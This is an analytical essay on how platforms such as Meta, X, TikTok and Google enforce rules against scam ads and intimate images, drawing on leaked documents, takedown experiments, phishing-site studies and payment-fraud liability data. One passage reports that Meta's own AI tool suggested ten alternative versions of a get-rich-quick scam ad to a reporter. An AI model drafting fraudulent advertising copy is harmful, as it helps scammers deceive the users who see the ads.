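In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and a bad "user experience". It told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue and the time people spent on Meta's platforms. Meta came close to stating the complainant-power explanation itself, although the complainants mattered because they could withhold business.

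The priority did not guarantee good enforcement. By early 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about their brands. It also ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers, which it wanted for virtual reality and AI. In April 2025 staff found an account impersonating Canada's prime minister that had run $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone said that Meta removed the ads for other reasons and had greatly expanded its staff working on scam ads in recent years.

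Ordinary users fared much worse. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that people on Facebook and Instagram filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, so it acted on about 4,000 a week. It aimed to lower the share it dismissed to no more than 75%, which would still leave up to about 75,000 valid reports a week without a proper response.

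The revenue explanation doesn't fit these reports well, because they concerned private messages, and Meta earns no advertising fee when a fraudster sends one. Low priority and the cost of reviewing reports are more likely reasons. Reviewers also had to separate valid reports from invalid ones, and Reuters doesn't say how many were invalid, so the cost may have been considerable.

Police sometimes had no more success with Meta than users did. After the Canadian air force recruiter's account was hijacked, her supervisor asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police for help and was told that Meta doesn't usually respond to the force's reports of hacked accounts.

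Complainants with legal standing can get better results. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations that a national regulator has approved. In 2025 Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages after reports from one of them, the Lithuanian disinformation research centre Debunk.org, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Debunk.org estimated that the pages had run about 5.9 million ads. Its legal status is only part of the reason for its success, because a specialist organisation also sends better evidence than a user who taps a report button.

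### The crackdown in China

The best evidence of what Meta could do comes from its business in China. Chinese residents can't legally use Facebook or Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. These advertisers spent $18.4 billion in 2024, up from $7.4 billion in 2022. Meta calculated that about 19% of the 2024 total came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content.

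Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of 2024 banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Chinese revenue. Then, according to a late-2024 document, the team was "asked to pause" its work, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and let new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms again. It also shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

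Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also reports Stone's claim that the teams concerned doubled their target for reducing fraud. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said. But in February 2025 managers wrote that Meta would stop trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of those from elsewhere, and would aim only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said that Meta did this to concentrate on the most serious risks worldwide.

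Higher spending by honest advertisers can't explain much of the fall in fraud's share of revenue. If the amount of fraud had stayed the same, Meta's Chinese revenue would have had to double in six months to halve the share. The fall therefore shows that Meta could remove a large part of the banned advertising from its worst market, although some of the advertisers might have found ways round the new controls if the team had carried on.

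The new agencies explain only a small part of the rebound, unless they grew very quickly. Lazarus puts their number at 4,000. By late 2024 they were bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. The rebound from 9% to 16% of Chinese revenue comes to about $1.3 billion a year, more than ten times the $120 million from those ads. Stone said that Meta stopped admitting new agencies again before the end of 2024.

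The agencies that Meta already worked with are the most likely source. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies and gave them a protection called "mistake prevention". When its software flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. The protection reduces false positives for large customers but increases false negatives. A classifier can't correct this, because Meta has decided in advance not to act on the score alone.

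In May 2025 staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million worth of prohibited ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing a small group of accounts that ran almost nothing but banned ads and brought in $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but it first wanted to be sure that sales staff wouldn't object.

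Meta's concern for honest customers is a poor explanation here, since human reviewers had already found that these accounts overwhelmingly ran banned ads. Stone said that the figures weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts as a result.

Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, concluded that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were encouraging corruption there. Meta began paying agencies a lower commission if they brought in too many bad ads, but Reuters found that many agencies' behaviour changed little. Leathern told Lazarus that Meta should go further and drop any agency whose ads break the rules too often over a quarter or a year. Meta would need only records of which agency placed each ad, not new technology.

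### Cleaning up the search results

Regulators can't see Meta's internal estimates, so some search its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. In 2024 Japanese officials were using it as a simple test of how well Meta was dealing with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all advertisers.

Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted suspicious ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. In one memo they reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not make verification compulsory.

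Staff described the aim as making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta then adopted the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, with a list of keywords for each country. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, and had its software recheck every ad that a search returned.

Stone replied that deleting scam ads was not misleading, because fewer of them in the library means fewer on the platform. He is right that the deletions were real. But suppose the regulators' keywords find 5% of the scam ads in a country. If Meta deletes only those ads, the number of scam ads falls by 5%, while a regulator who repeats the search finds none. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this distortion when somebody measures only part of a job. It also means that outsiders can no longer use those searches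 to estimate how common scam ads are.

### Google and TikTok

The available evidence suggests that Google and TikTok were stricter than Meta, although they also sell advertising and have the same protection under Section 230. That difference would suggest that neither US law nor the business model determines how strictly a company enforces its rules. In April 2025 Meta's staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was "easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". Propellerfish found that would-be offenders in China regarded Meta's enforcement as inconsistent. It described TikTok as "stricter" and noted that Google carried out thorough identity checks.

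Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and it said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. It accepted a cost that Meta was still resisting. Google may have had more to gain from verification, or less to lose, but no comparable leak shows how its managers made the decision. Google has not always pressed for stricter rules. In Hong Kong, Meta's staff wrote that they had presented a "united front" with Google behind a voluntary charter against scams, after which officials relaxed rules that would have required verification of financial advertisers. Google said it had joined of its own accord.

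Removal figures are less helpful, because a company can remove more scam ads either by catching a larger share of them or by receiving more. Platformer treats Google's removal of 415 million scam ads in 2024, compared with Meta's 134 million for most of 2025, as a sign that Meta underperforms, but Google also sells more advertising. Platformer adds that no platform publishes the share of its ads that are scams.

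Figures on victims have a similar weakness. A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. Uren wonders how many of those cases involved only a fraudster talking to a victim on WhatsApp. Such cases would be little evidence of how well Meta controls its ads. Meta's platforms are also so large that they would account for many scams even if their users were at no greater risk than users elsewhere.

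### What Meta has done since

Meta responded to the first article with its own figures. Its *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) stated that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months. User reports are an imperfect measure, because people may stop reporting if they think nobody will act. In March 2026, Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) raised the company's count of scam ads removed in 2025 to more than 159 million, 92% of them removed before anyone reported them. The 92% doesn't account for scam ads that Meta failed to remove.

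Meta could publish a better measure of scam ads. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules, for several other kinds of content. On Instagram, for example, nudity and sexual activity made up between 0.09% and 0.11% of views. For scam ads, the report gives only removals, though Meta promises fuller data later.

The largest change is in advertiser verification. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and the company aims for 90% by the end of 2026. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. When reporters asked why the target wasn't 100%, Meta answered that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

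Meta's target is easier to reach than a comparison with Google's figure suggests, because it is measured by revenue rather than by number of advertisers. Large companies buy most of the advertising, so Meta could verify the sources of 90% of its revenue and leave most of its advertisers unchecked. At 2025 levels, the remaining 10% would be about $20 billion, more than the disputed estimate for scams and banned goods. Still, the target goes well beyond the "reactive only" stance of 2024. Meta set it after the leak, while several governments were considering new laws, so it is hard to say whether the leak or the possible laws prompted the change.

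Meta has also introduced AI systems that look for fake celebrities and links to copies of real companies' websites. It warns users about suspicious friend requests, and in March 2026 it signed an agreement with other companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, to work together against scams. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. Meta (2026) concedes in its September threat report that such disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and describes signs that scam compounds in Southeast Asia are moving to new countries. This limits what one company can achieve against organised crime, but it doesn't explain why Meta kept advertisers it had already identified.

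The European Commission was not persuaded by these measures. In preliminary findings of 3 December 2026, it said the risk from scam ads had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, as ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports, and pointed again to the 159 million ads it had removed. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum fine would be over $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion that Meta's staff had expected to pay.

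## Experiments and measurements of removal speed

In 2024, researchers tested whether X would respond differently if somebody complained about the same item in a different way. Leaked documents can't show this, though they can show how managers weighed the complaints they received.

### Fifty images and two complaint forms

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to create nude images of five invented women and posted ten copies of each on X. They reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, after an average of 20.3 hours. It removed none in the nudity group over the next three weeks.

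The researchers set up ten new accounts, and each one posted all five images with the same hashtags. Posing as the women in the pictures, they reported the posts from five accounts through X's copyright form and those from the other five through its nudity form. In the copyright complaints, the woman claimed to own the photo and said she did not consent to its posting. In the nudity complaints, she said the photo was of her and she did not consent.

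Both groups contained the same pictures and had the same supposed complainants, so neither the difficulty of judging an image nor the influence of the person complaining explains the result. Advertising income doesn't explain it either, since the posts averaged about eight views. The main remaining difference is that X risks losing its safe harbour if it ignores a valid copyright notice, but in 2024 no federal law required it to act on a report of non-consensual nudity.

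X also temporarily suspended all five accounts reported for copyright infringement. It did nothing to the other five, although its policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posts such images.

X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, because all copies of the same woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other. It may therefore have made only five decisions on those reports, not 25. Even so, the result is unlikely to be chance. If X had made ten decisions, one for each woman on each form, and had removed five batches at random, the probability of removing all five copyright batches would be 1 in 252.

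The two forms differed in other ways. The copyright notices were longer, because X had asked for more information after a brief one in a trial. They also linked to an original picture that a reviewer could compare with the post. The nudity form required an official ID, which the invented women did not have, so X may have had a reason to set those reports aside. The study covers only X, at a time when the platform had become more tolerant of many kinds of content under Elon Musk. All five invented women were young and white.

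Posting nude images to test a company raises ethical problems. Li and colleagues used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces did not match real people, and they did nothing to draw more viewers to the posts. They chose X partly because sites such as Reddit rely on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the images.

A real victim would find the copyright form harder to use. Even if she owns the copyright, X passes her name and street address to whoever posted the picture, who may be her abuser. Each report also removes only one copy. When the researchers reported one post in a trial, an identical picture on the same account stayed up. In an interview with Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Li said that survivors have to search for the images, report them, check what happens and start again when the pictures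 reappear elsewhere.

Researchers could now repeat the experiment with both reporting forms backed by a legal duty. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images, and X had added a reporting option for it by May 2026, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

### False copyright notices

X acted on every copyright notice about the pictures, although the notices were false because the women who claimed to own the pictures did not exist. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes two earlier experiments that tested whether internet companies check such claims.

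In 2003 a group at Oxford posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, with one British and one American hosting company. They complained anonymously to both that the text infringed copyright. The British company removed the extract. The American company asked for the declaration that the DMCA requires, which is made under penalty of perjury. The researchers weren't prepared to make one, so the text stayed up.

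A Dutch project tried something similar in 2004 with ten internet providers and a text from 1871. Seven removed the text, taking between three hours and three days. Some had lost the first complaint and acted only after a reminder.

Moore and Clayton suspected that the American company would also have removed Mill's text if the researchers had been willing to perjure themselves. The experiment on X supports this, since Li and colleagues supplied the signature and legal statements that X asked for, and X removed every image. Having to make a false declaration may deter some complainants, but it doesn't make the company check the claim. Moore and Clayton also note that no customer objected to the removals in the early experiments, though a real website owner might have.

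Fast removal may therefore be over-removal, and is poor evidence of accurate enforcement.

### Phishing sites and the people who pursued them

Moore and Clayton compared how long several kinds of illegal website stayed online in 2007 and 2008, when much online fraud relied on separate websites instead of ads on social media. Some were phishing sites, which impersonate a bank or another company to steal passwords. Others belonged to fake escrow agents, who offer to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive and then keep it. Others recruited "money mules", who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, often believing they have found a real job.

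| Type of website | Who tried to remove it | Sites | Mean lifetime in hours | Median lifetime in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, known to the impersonated company | The company | 345 | about 4 | 0 |
| Phishing, missed by that company | No company effort | 243 | about 110 | 10 to 29 |
| Phishing on "fast-flux" networks | Banks and their contractors | 314 | 96 | 25.5 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 | 24.5 |
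| Recruitment of money mules | Mostly volunteers | 67 | 308 | 188 |
| Child abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Illegal pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 | 1,405 |

The first two rows cover attacks on two brands owned by one e-commerce company. The median of zero means that most of the sites the company knew about were already down when the researchers first checked them. Hosts removed the sites because the company asked them to, although no law specified what a phishing notice had to contain or what would happen to a host that ignored one, and courts were rarely involved.

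Criminals used fast-flux networks to hide both phishing sites and illegal pharmacies behind a rapidly changing set of hijacked computers, so the only practical way to remove either kind of site was to have its domain name suspended. The pharmacies still lasted 14 times as long as the phishing sites. Banks were pursuing the phishing sites, while Moore and Clayton found almost no sign that anyone was pursuing the pharmacies.

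Two sets of mule-recruitment sites allow an even closer comparison. In October 2007, criminals impersonated a real business, the Draper Investment Company, under seven domain names. All seven sites disappeared at the same time, after an average of 40 hours. About a week later, the same design came back under the name of a fictitious company, Cronos Investment, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average. Moore and Clayton infer that Draper had defended its name, while there was no real company to complain about the Cronos sites.

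Most impersonated companies did less than Draper and only put a warning on their own websites. The banks also did not try to remove the mule-recruitment sites, although these helped criminals take money out of bank customers' accounts. Clayton explained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites* that the sites harmed the whole industry, so no single bank would act against them. This is Olson's problem of collective action, and it affected large organisations as well as individual victims.

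Competition also weakened the campaign against phishing. Banks hired firms to find and remove fake sites, but these firms did not share their lists of sites. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore persuaded two firms to let him compare their lists and found that more than a third of the pages impersonating their clients were unknown to the firm responsible for removing them.

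These comparisons are not experiments, and the phishing sites a company knew about may have been easier to find or remove than the ones it missed. The hosts also had little reason to resist, since many were providers of free web space or people whose computers criminals had hijacked. They earned little or nothing from the fraud, unlike a platform that sells ads to scammers.

### Legal pressure or a determined complainant

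Li told Hindi that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Moore and Clayton concluded that the incentives of the person asking for removal outweigh the available penalties. Both conclusions can be true because the teams varied different things. Li and colleagues kept the complainants the same and changed the legal basis of the complaint. Moore and Clayton compared complainants who differed greatly in how hard they tried, mostly where no specific law governed the request.

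Moore and Clayton's strongest evidence against the importance of law is that websites with child abuse images stayed up for an average of 30 days, even though the material was illegal in almost every country. But the delay came largely from how complaints reached hosts. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, contacted hosts directly only in the UK, where it expected removal within a couple of days at most. For sites abroad, it passed reports to the police or a partner hotline. The American hotline told only its own members, so many American hosts were not notified promptly. Since a penalty for ignoring notices can't speed up a host that hasn't received one, the slow removals show that a strict law needs somebody to invoke it, but they don't show that hosts would ignore the law after being notified.

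A simple calculation shows how both conclusions can be right:

expected cost of ignoring a complaint = chance that the complainant pursues it × cost to the company if they do

Suppose a successful copyright suit would cost a platform $30,000 and one complainant in 100 would sue and win. Ignoring a notice would then cost the platform $300 on average. If the law gives complainants no claim, even the most determined can't impose that cost. If everyone has a claim but only one person in 100,000 can afford to use it, the average cost is 30 cents. A legal right therefore raises the cost of ignoring notices more when more complainants can afford to sue.

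This may also explain why X acted for five unknown women with no lawyers. X can't easily tell which copyright complainants will sue, so it has reason to treat them all alike. The women benefited from a procedure that X maintains partly because of more powerful copyright owners. Banks similarly used copyright complaints in the early days of phishing. Moore and Clayton heard that in 2003 it was often more effective to tell a host about the stolen logos, or even an unlicensed font, than about the fraud.

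Even without a legal penalty for ignoring complaints, repeated messages from a bank can be enough to persuade a host to remove a phishing site that earns it nothing. A platform should be harder to persuade when it earns money from what it is asked to remove, which can be tested with scam ads.

### Complaints about paid ads

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is an expert and persistent complainant, but it has no power to penalise Meta. For one week in November 2025, it looked for ads on Meta's platforms for currency trading and similar high-risk products. It found 1,052 from advertisers it had not authorised to promote such products, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026). Advertisers that the FCA had already reported to Meta placed 56% of these ads.

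Meta needed only to check whether the FCA had authorised these advertisers, not to guess their intentions. It had promised in 2022 to accept financial ads in Britain only from authorised firms. A Meta spokesman denied that the company ignores the FCA and said it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. Nobody outside Meta knows how many such ads ran that week, so outsiders can't use the count to work out what share Meta stopped. But the repeat offenders suggest that persistent reporting without legal power achieves less when the offender is paying the company.

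Banks, which had phishing sites removed within hours in 2008, also seem to have trouble getting scam ads removed. In the summer of 2025 the campaign group Reset Tech searched Meta's public ad library for ads that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut. Of the 2,913 ads it found, it judged 51% to be likely scams because they had at least three warning signs, such as impossible returns or a suspicious web address. Meta called the criteria subjective. The count also doesn't show how many of these ads the banks had reported, so it is weaker evidence than the FCA's.

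A Reuters reporter also created a Facebook ad that teased returns of 10% a week and submitted it in Britain, where Meta faced no fine for running scam ads, and in Australia, where it could be fined up to A$50 million. In both countries, the reporter did not tick the box declaring that the ad was for financial services. Meta ran the ad in Britain but blocked it in Australia, where it asked for proof of authorisation from the financial regulator.

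The result fits the liability explanation, but one attempt in each country is weak evidence. If Meta approved half of such ads at random in both countries, the test would still give this result a quarter of the time. Meta attributed the difference to improvements in how it verifies financial advertisers in Australia. That supports the liability explanation if the threat of fines prompted the improvements. It also shows that Meta had a stricter check it was not using in Britain.

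Horwitz (2025) tested Meta's advertising system with ads for his own get-rich-quick scheme. He asked viewers whether they wanted to make 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year, and showed money raining down on a man at a computer. He used his real name and placed the ads through three resellers, who charged him a slightly higher commission after he told each of them that he intended to break Meta's rules. Meta began approving the ads within 20 minutes, and they reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

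The resellers gave Horwitz access to accounts rented out by large Chinese agencies, which had Meta's "mistake prevention" protection. In an early test, he confirmed that Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads immediately when the advertiser has no such agency. His later ads may have survived because of this protection or because the software didn't flag them. Meta's own AI tool also suggested ten alternative versions, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", but Horwitz declined to use them.

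Verification laws in Taiwan and Singapore prevented the ads from running there. After Reuters showed Meta that agencies in its official partner directory were openly offering to break its rules, Meta deleted the directory and began reviewing some of the partners.

### Scam reports on three platforms

A larger test followed in the European Union and Albania. Between December 2025 and March 2026, consumer groups in 13 countries reported 893 ads for suspected financial scams to Meta, TikTok and Google. The results are in *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), by BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations.

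| | Meta | TikTok | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads reported | 503 | 360 | 30 |
| Removed after the report | 29% | 22% | 60% |
| Report rejected | 43% | 21% | 23% |
| Report ignored | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Ad already removed before review | 10% | 37% | 0% |

Together, the companies removed 27% of the ads in response to the reports and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports. TikTok removed the smallest share of ads after a report, but it said that it had already taken down another 37%. If that is true, 59% of the ads reported to TikTok came down, about the same as at Google and well above Meta's 39%. Google's result is also uncertain because it is based on only 30 ads. Even if those were a random sample, its true removal rate could be from about 42% to 75%.

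The consumer groups themselves decided which ads were fraudulent, so some of the rejections may have been right. BEUC's figures don't include how long each removal took or a comparison with copyright complaints. Google said it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run, and Meta again cited its total removals for 2025, in replies quoted in Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. Neither figure measures what happens to ads that run and are then reported.

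These results count against the simplest version of the liability explanation, because the companies left up many of the reported ads even though they can lose their protection under the Digital Services Act by ignoring a clear report. That threat is less immediate than the one behind a DMCA notice, however, because a copyright owner can seek statutory damages, while a consumer group that reports a scam ad usually has no loss of its own to claim. The companies also have to decide whether an ad is fraudulent, whereas X could act on a signed copyright notice without deciding who owned the picture.

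### The time before anyone complains

Most of this evidence concerns what happens after somebody reports an item. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the whole time from posting to removal. It used 2024 removals that platforms had explicitly classed as illegal content in the EU's DSA Transparency Database, to which they submit a record of each moderation decision.

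The database counts delay from posting to removal, including the time before anyone finds the content, so comparing its figures across platforms is misleading and can make copyright enforcement look slow. The average delay was 276 days for copyright violations on YouTube, and 54 days for fraud and 6 days for non-consensual intimate images on TikTok. But a rights holder may find a copy that has been on YouTube for years, and even if YouTube removes it the same day, the database records a delay of years. Li and colleagues waited 17 to 19 days before they sent their copyright notices, so on this measure X's removals would have taken 18 to 20 days instead of less than one.

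The YouTube data also include only 375,531 copyright removals, compared with 2.2 billion Content ID claims that year. These removals may be mostly of copies that Content ID missed.

The comparison within TikTok is more useful, because the company and the measure are the same. Fraud took longer than any of the other ten categories, including harassment at 4 days and terrorism at 8. Truong and colleagues estimated these averages by fitting a curve in which the share of items still online after *t* days is

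share remaining = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average delay. With a τ of 54 days, 57% of the fraudulent posts that TikTok eventually removed would still be online after 30 days. With a τ of 6 days, less than 1% of the intimate images would be. The fitted averages are optimistic, because more items stayed online for a very long time than the curve predicts.

This difference fits the technical explanation, since people often discover fraud late, while the person in an intimate image can recognise it at once. It could also reflect the priority TikTok gives each harm. The database doesn't record when somebody first reported an item, so it can't be used to distinguish slow discovery from a slow response. Truong and colleagues think much of the delay comes before detection, because most platforms report a median response time of less than 24 hours after receiving a notice.

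The data also omit content that platforms never removed. If X had reported Li's experiment accurately, the database would contain the 25 copyright removals but not the 25 images that X left up. X's enforcement against intimate images would not appear slow, because there would be no delays to average. Truong and colleagues excluded X from their study because its submissions contained suspicious patterns, not because of this omission.

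To estimate how much delay matters, Truong and colleagues simulated the spread of posts through a network of about 10,000 accounts based on Twitter data. When the average delay was below nine hours, removal prevented at least 95% of the exposure to illegal posts. With an average delay of one day, it prevented only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference. The model assumes that people share illegal posts as readily as legal ones, and it covers posts that spread from follower to follower. Paid ads can spread faster because the platform delivers them directly. Horwitz's advertising reached 20,000 people in a week on a budget of about $300.

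## Payment fraud before and after banks became liable

A bank earns little from a fraudulent payment, so it loses less by blocking one than a platform loses by turning away an advertiser. The effect of liability is therefore easier to see in payments than in advertising. The rules on who pays for fraud have differed between countries and still differ between types of payment. Britain changed its rules for one type in October 2024.

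### Disputed cash withdrawals

The American rule on cash machines goes back to Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer who denied making several withdrawals. Citibank insisted that she must have made them, but the judge decided that this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. After that case, Anderson explains, US banks had to refund a disputed electronic payment within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud. British banks went on claiming that their systems were infallible. They told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

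Under the British approach, banks could overlook fraud for a long time. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes a bank clerk who issued an extra card for a customer's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank refused to believe the customer and discovered the thief only when he confessed. In another case, two men watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. A New York bank had seen the same fraud years earlier and filled the area with security staff until they caught the thief. The English bank hit hardest kept printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, when Anderson repeated the fraud on television.

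Anderson later wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* that US banks "suffered much less fraud" than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, even though they spent less on security. Moore restates the finding as higher losses per head in Britain. The lower American spending puzzled Anderson for years. In *Security Economics* (2012), he recalls that the economist Hal Varian suggested in 2000 that the explanation was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences. In Varian's view, British banks had grown careless because their customers were paying for the fraud.

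The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither Anderson nor Moore gives loss figures to support the comparison. Anderson's survey drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, on victims' statements, and on published work. He carried it out as an expert adviser to hundreds of customers suing the banks, and he withheld some material for legal reasons.

Nobody had good British figures, because the banks kept no central record of complaints. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two in three million cash-machine transactions each day. During the lawsuit the official estimate rose to one in 34,000, more than 40 times as high, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. Banks that reject most complaints will record less fraud, so official figures probably understated the problem in Britain. Such undercounting would make the evidence for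 Anderson's conclusion look weaker, but it also means that nobody can say how large the difference was.

### Scoring card payments

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card scores the payment for fraud risk while the customer waits. Its software compares the amount, shop, location and device with the cardholder's past spending and with recent fraud on other cards. The bank approves the payment, declines it or asks for more proof, such as a one-time passcode. A platform has no comparable history for a new advertiser. Cardholders also notice and report payments they didn't make fairly quickly, which gives the bank labelled examples of fraud. If the software flags a legitimate payment, the harm is limited because the customer can usually confirm the payment and try again.

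The cost of card fraud falls mainly on card issuers and merchants. The Atlanta Fed estimated that in the United States in 2006, issuers bore 59% of $3.4 billion in losses and merchants bore 41%, excluding any losses to cardholders. In Britain, the law protects victims of unauthorised fraud, in which somebody else makes the payment, and banks refund them in full in more than 98% of cases, according to FF News. This percentage may overstate how often victims are refunded, because it excludes customers whose banks refuse to accept that there was a fraud. Anderson complained in *The Bank Fraud Resource Page* that British banks routinely told customers who disputed chip-card payments that the system was secure and that the customers must be mistaken or lying.

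Recent American figures show that protecting customers does not guarantee low fraud. Hayashi (2019), in *Payment Card Fraud Rates in the United States Relative to Other Countries*, found that the overall card fraud rate was higher in the US than in Australia, France or the UK. In 2023, fraud accounted for about 14 cents of every $100 that Americans spent in person with debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and about 5 cents on other debit networks. The rates for debit and credit cards together were 1 cent in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area, according to Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026).

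One reason is that the US began moving to chip cards in earnest only in 2015, years after other countries (Atlanta Fed, 2020). Splitting fraud losses between banks and merchants may have contributed to the delay, since a bank that pays for safer cards has to share the savings with merchants. American cardholders also still bear some of the losses, including nearly a quarter of in-person fraud losses in 2023 on the debit networks with the lower fraud rate.

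### Payments the victim makes

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the fraudster persuades the victim to send the money. Moore describes losing $789.99 this way in April 2024, when he paid a PayPal request because he misunderstood a text message from his spouse and thought she had bought something. When he reported the scam the next evening, PayPal closed the case within 18 minutes because he had authorised the payment. It didn't suggest that he contact his bank, although the payment had not yet cleared. Neither PayPal nor the bank refunded him.

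The table combines British figures for both kinds of fraud from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, as reported by Payment Expert (2026), Computer Weekly, City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| | Unauthorised fraud | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in 2025 | £703.4 million, down 5% | £576.4 million, up 19% |
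| Losses in the first half of 2026 | £343.5 million, down 2% | £316 million, up 22% |
| Average loss per case in 2025 | about £190 | about £2,000 |
| Refunds to victims | in full in over 98% of cases | 61% of losses in 2025 |

Most unauthorised fraud involves cards. Card fraud losses came to £594.9 million in 2025, including £423.5 million from criminals using a card's details without presenting the card (Business Quarter, *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m*, 2026). Each case in these figures is a card or account, so a person with two stolen cards counts twice (UK Finance, 2026).

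Banks stopped a further £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That figure must cover only unauthorised fraud, because including APP losses would reduce it to 57p. In the first half of 2026 banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, again 70p of every £1, according to BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%*. A similar figure for APP fraud would be harder to produce, because when a bank talks a customer out of a payment, it often can't confirm that the payment was a scam.

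Moore attributes the contrast between the two kinds of fraud to liability. By his count, Americans reported losing $628 million to the FBI in 2023 through frauds for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, and $11.5 billion through frauds for which they usually aren't. But people whose bank has refunded them have little reason to complain to the FBI. Its total for card and cheque fraud in 2023 was only $174 million, a small fraction of what card fraud had cost issuers and merchants 17 years earlier. The true gap must therefore be much smaller than the one in Moore's figures.

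APP fraud is also harder to detect. Checking the payer's identity doesn't help, because the real customer makes the payment, usually from their own phone. UK Finance says that banks now have to look for signs that someone is manipulating the customer. A bank can look for an unusually large payment to a new payee, or a receiving account that fills up and empties quickly. But many honest payments look unusual too, such as a deposit on a house. In 2023 APP scams took only about £181 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the system that carries most of this fraud, so a bank that stopped every unusual transfer would mostly stop honest ones. If the bank calls the customer to check, the fraudster may already have told them what to say.

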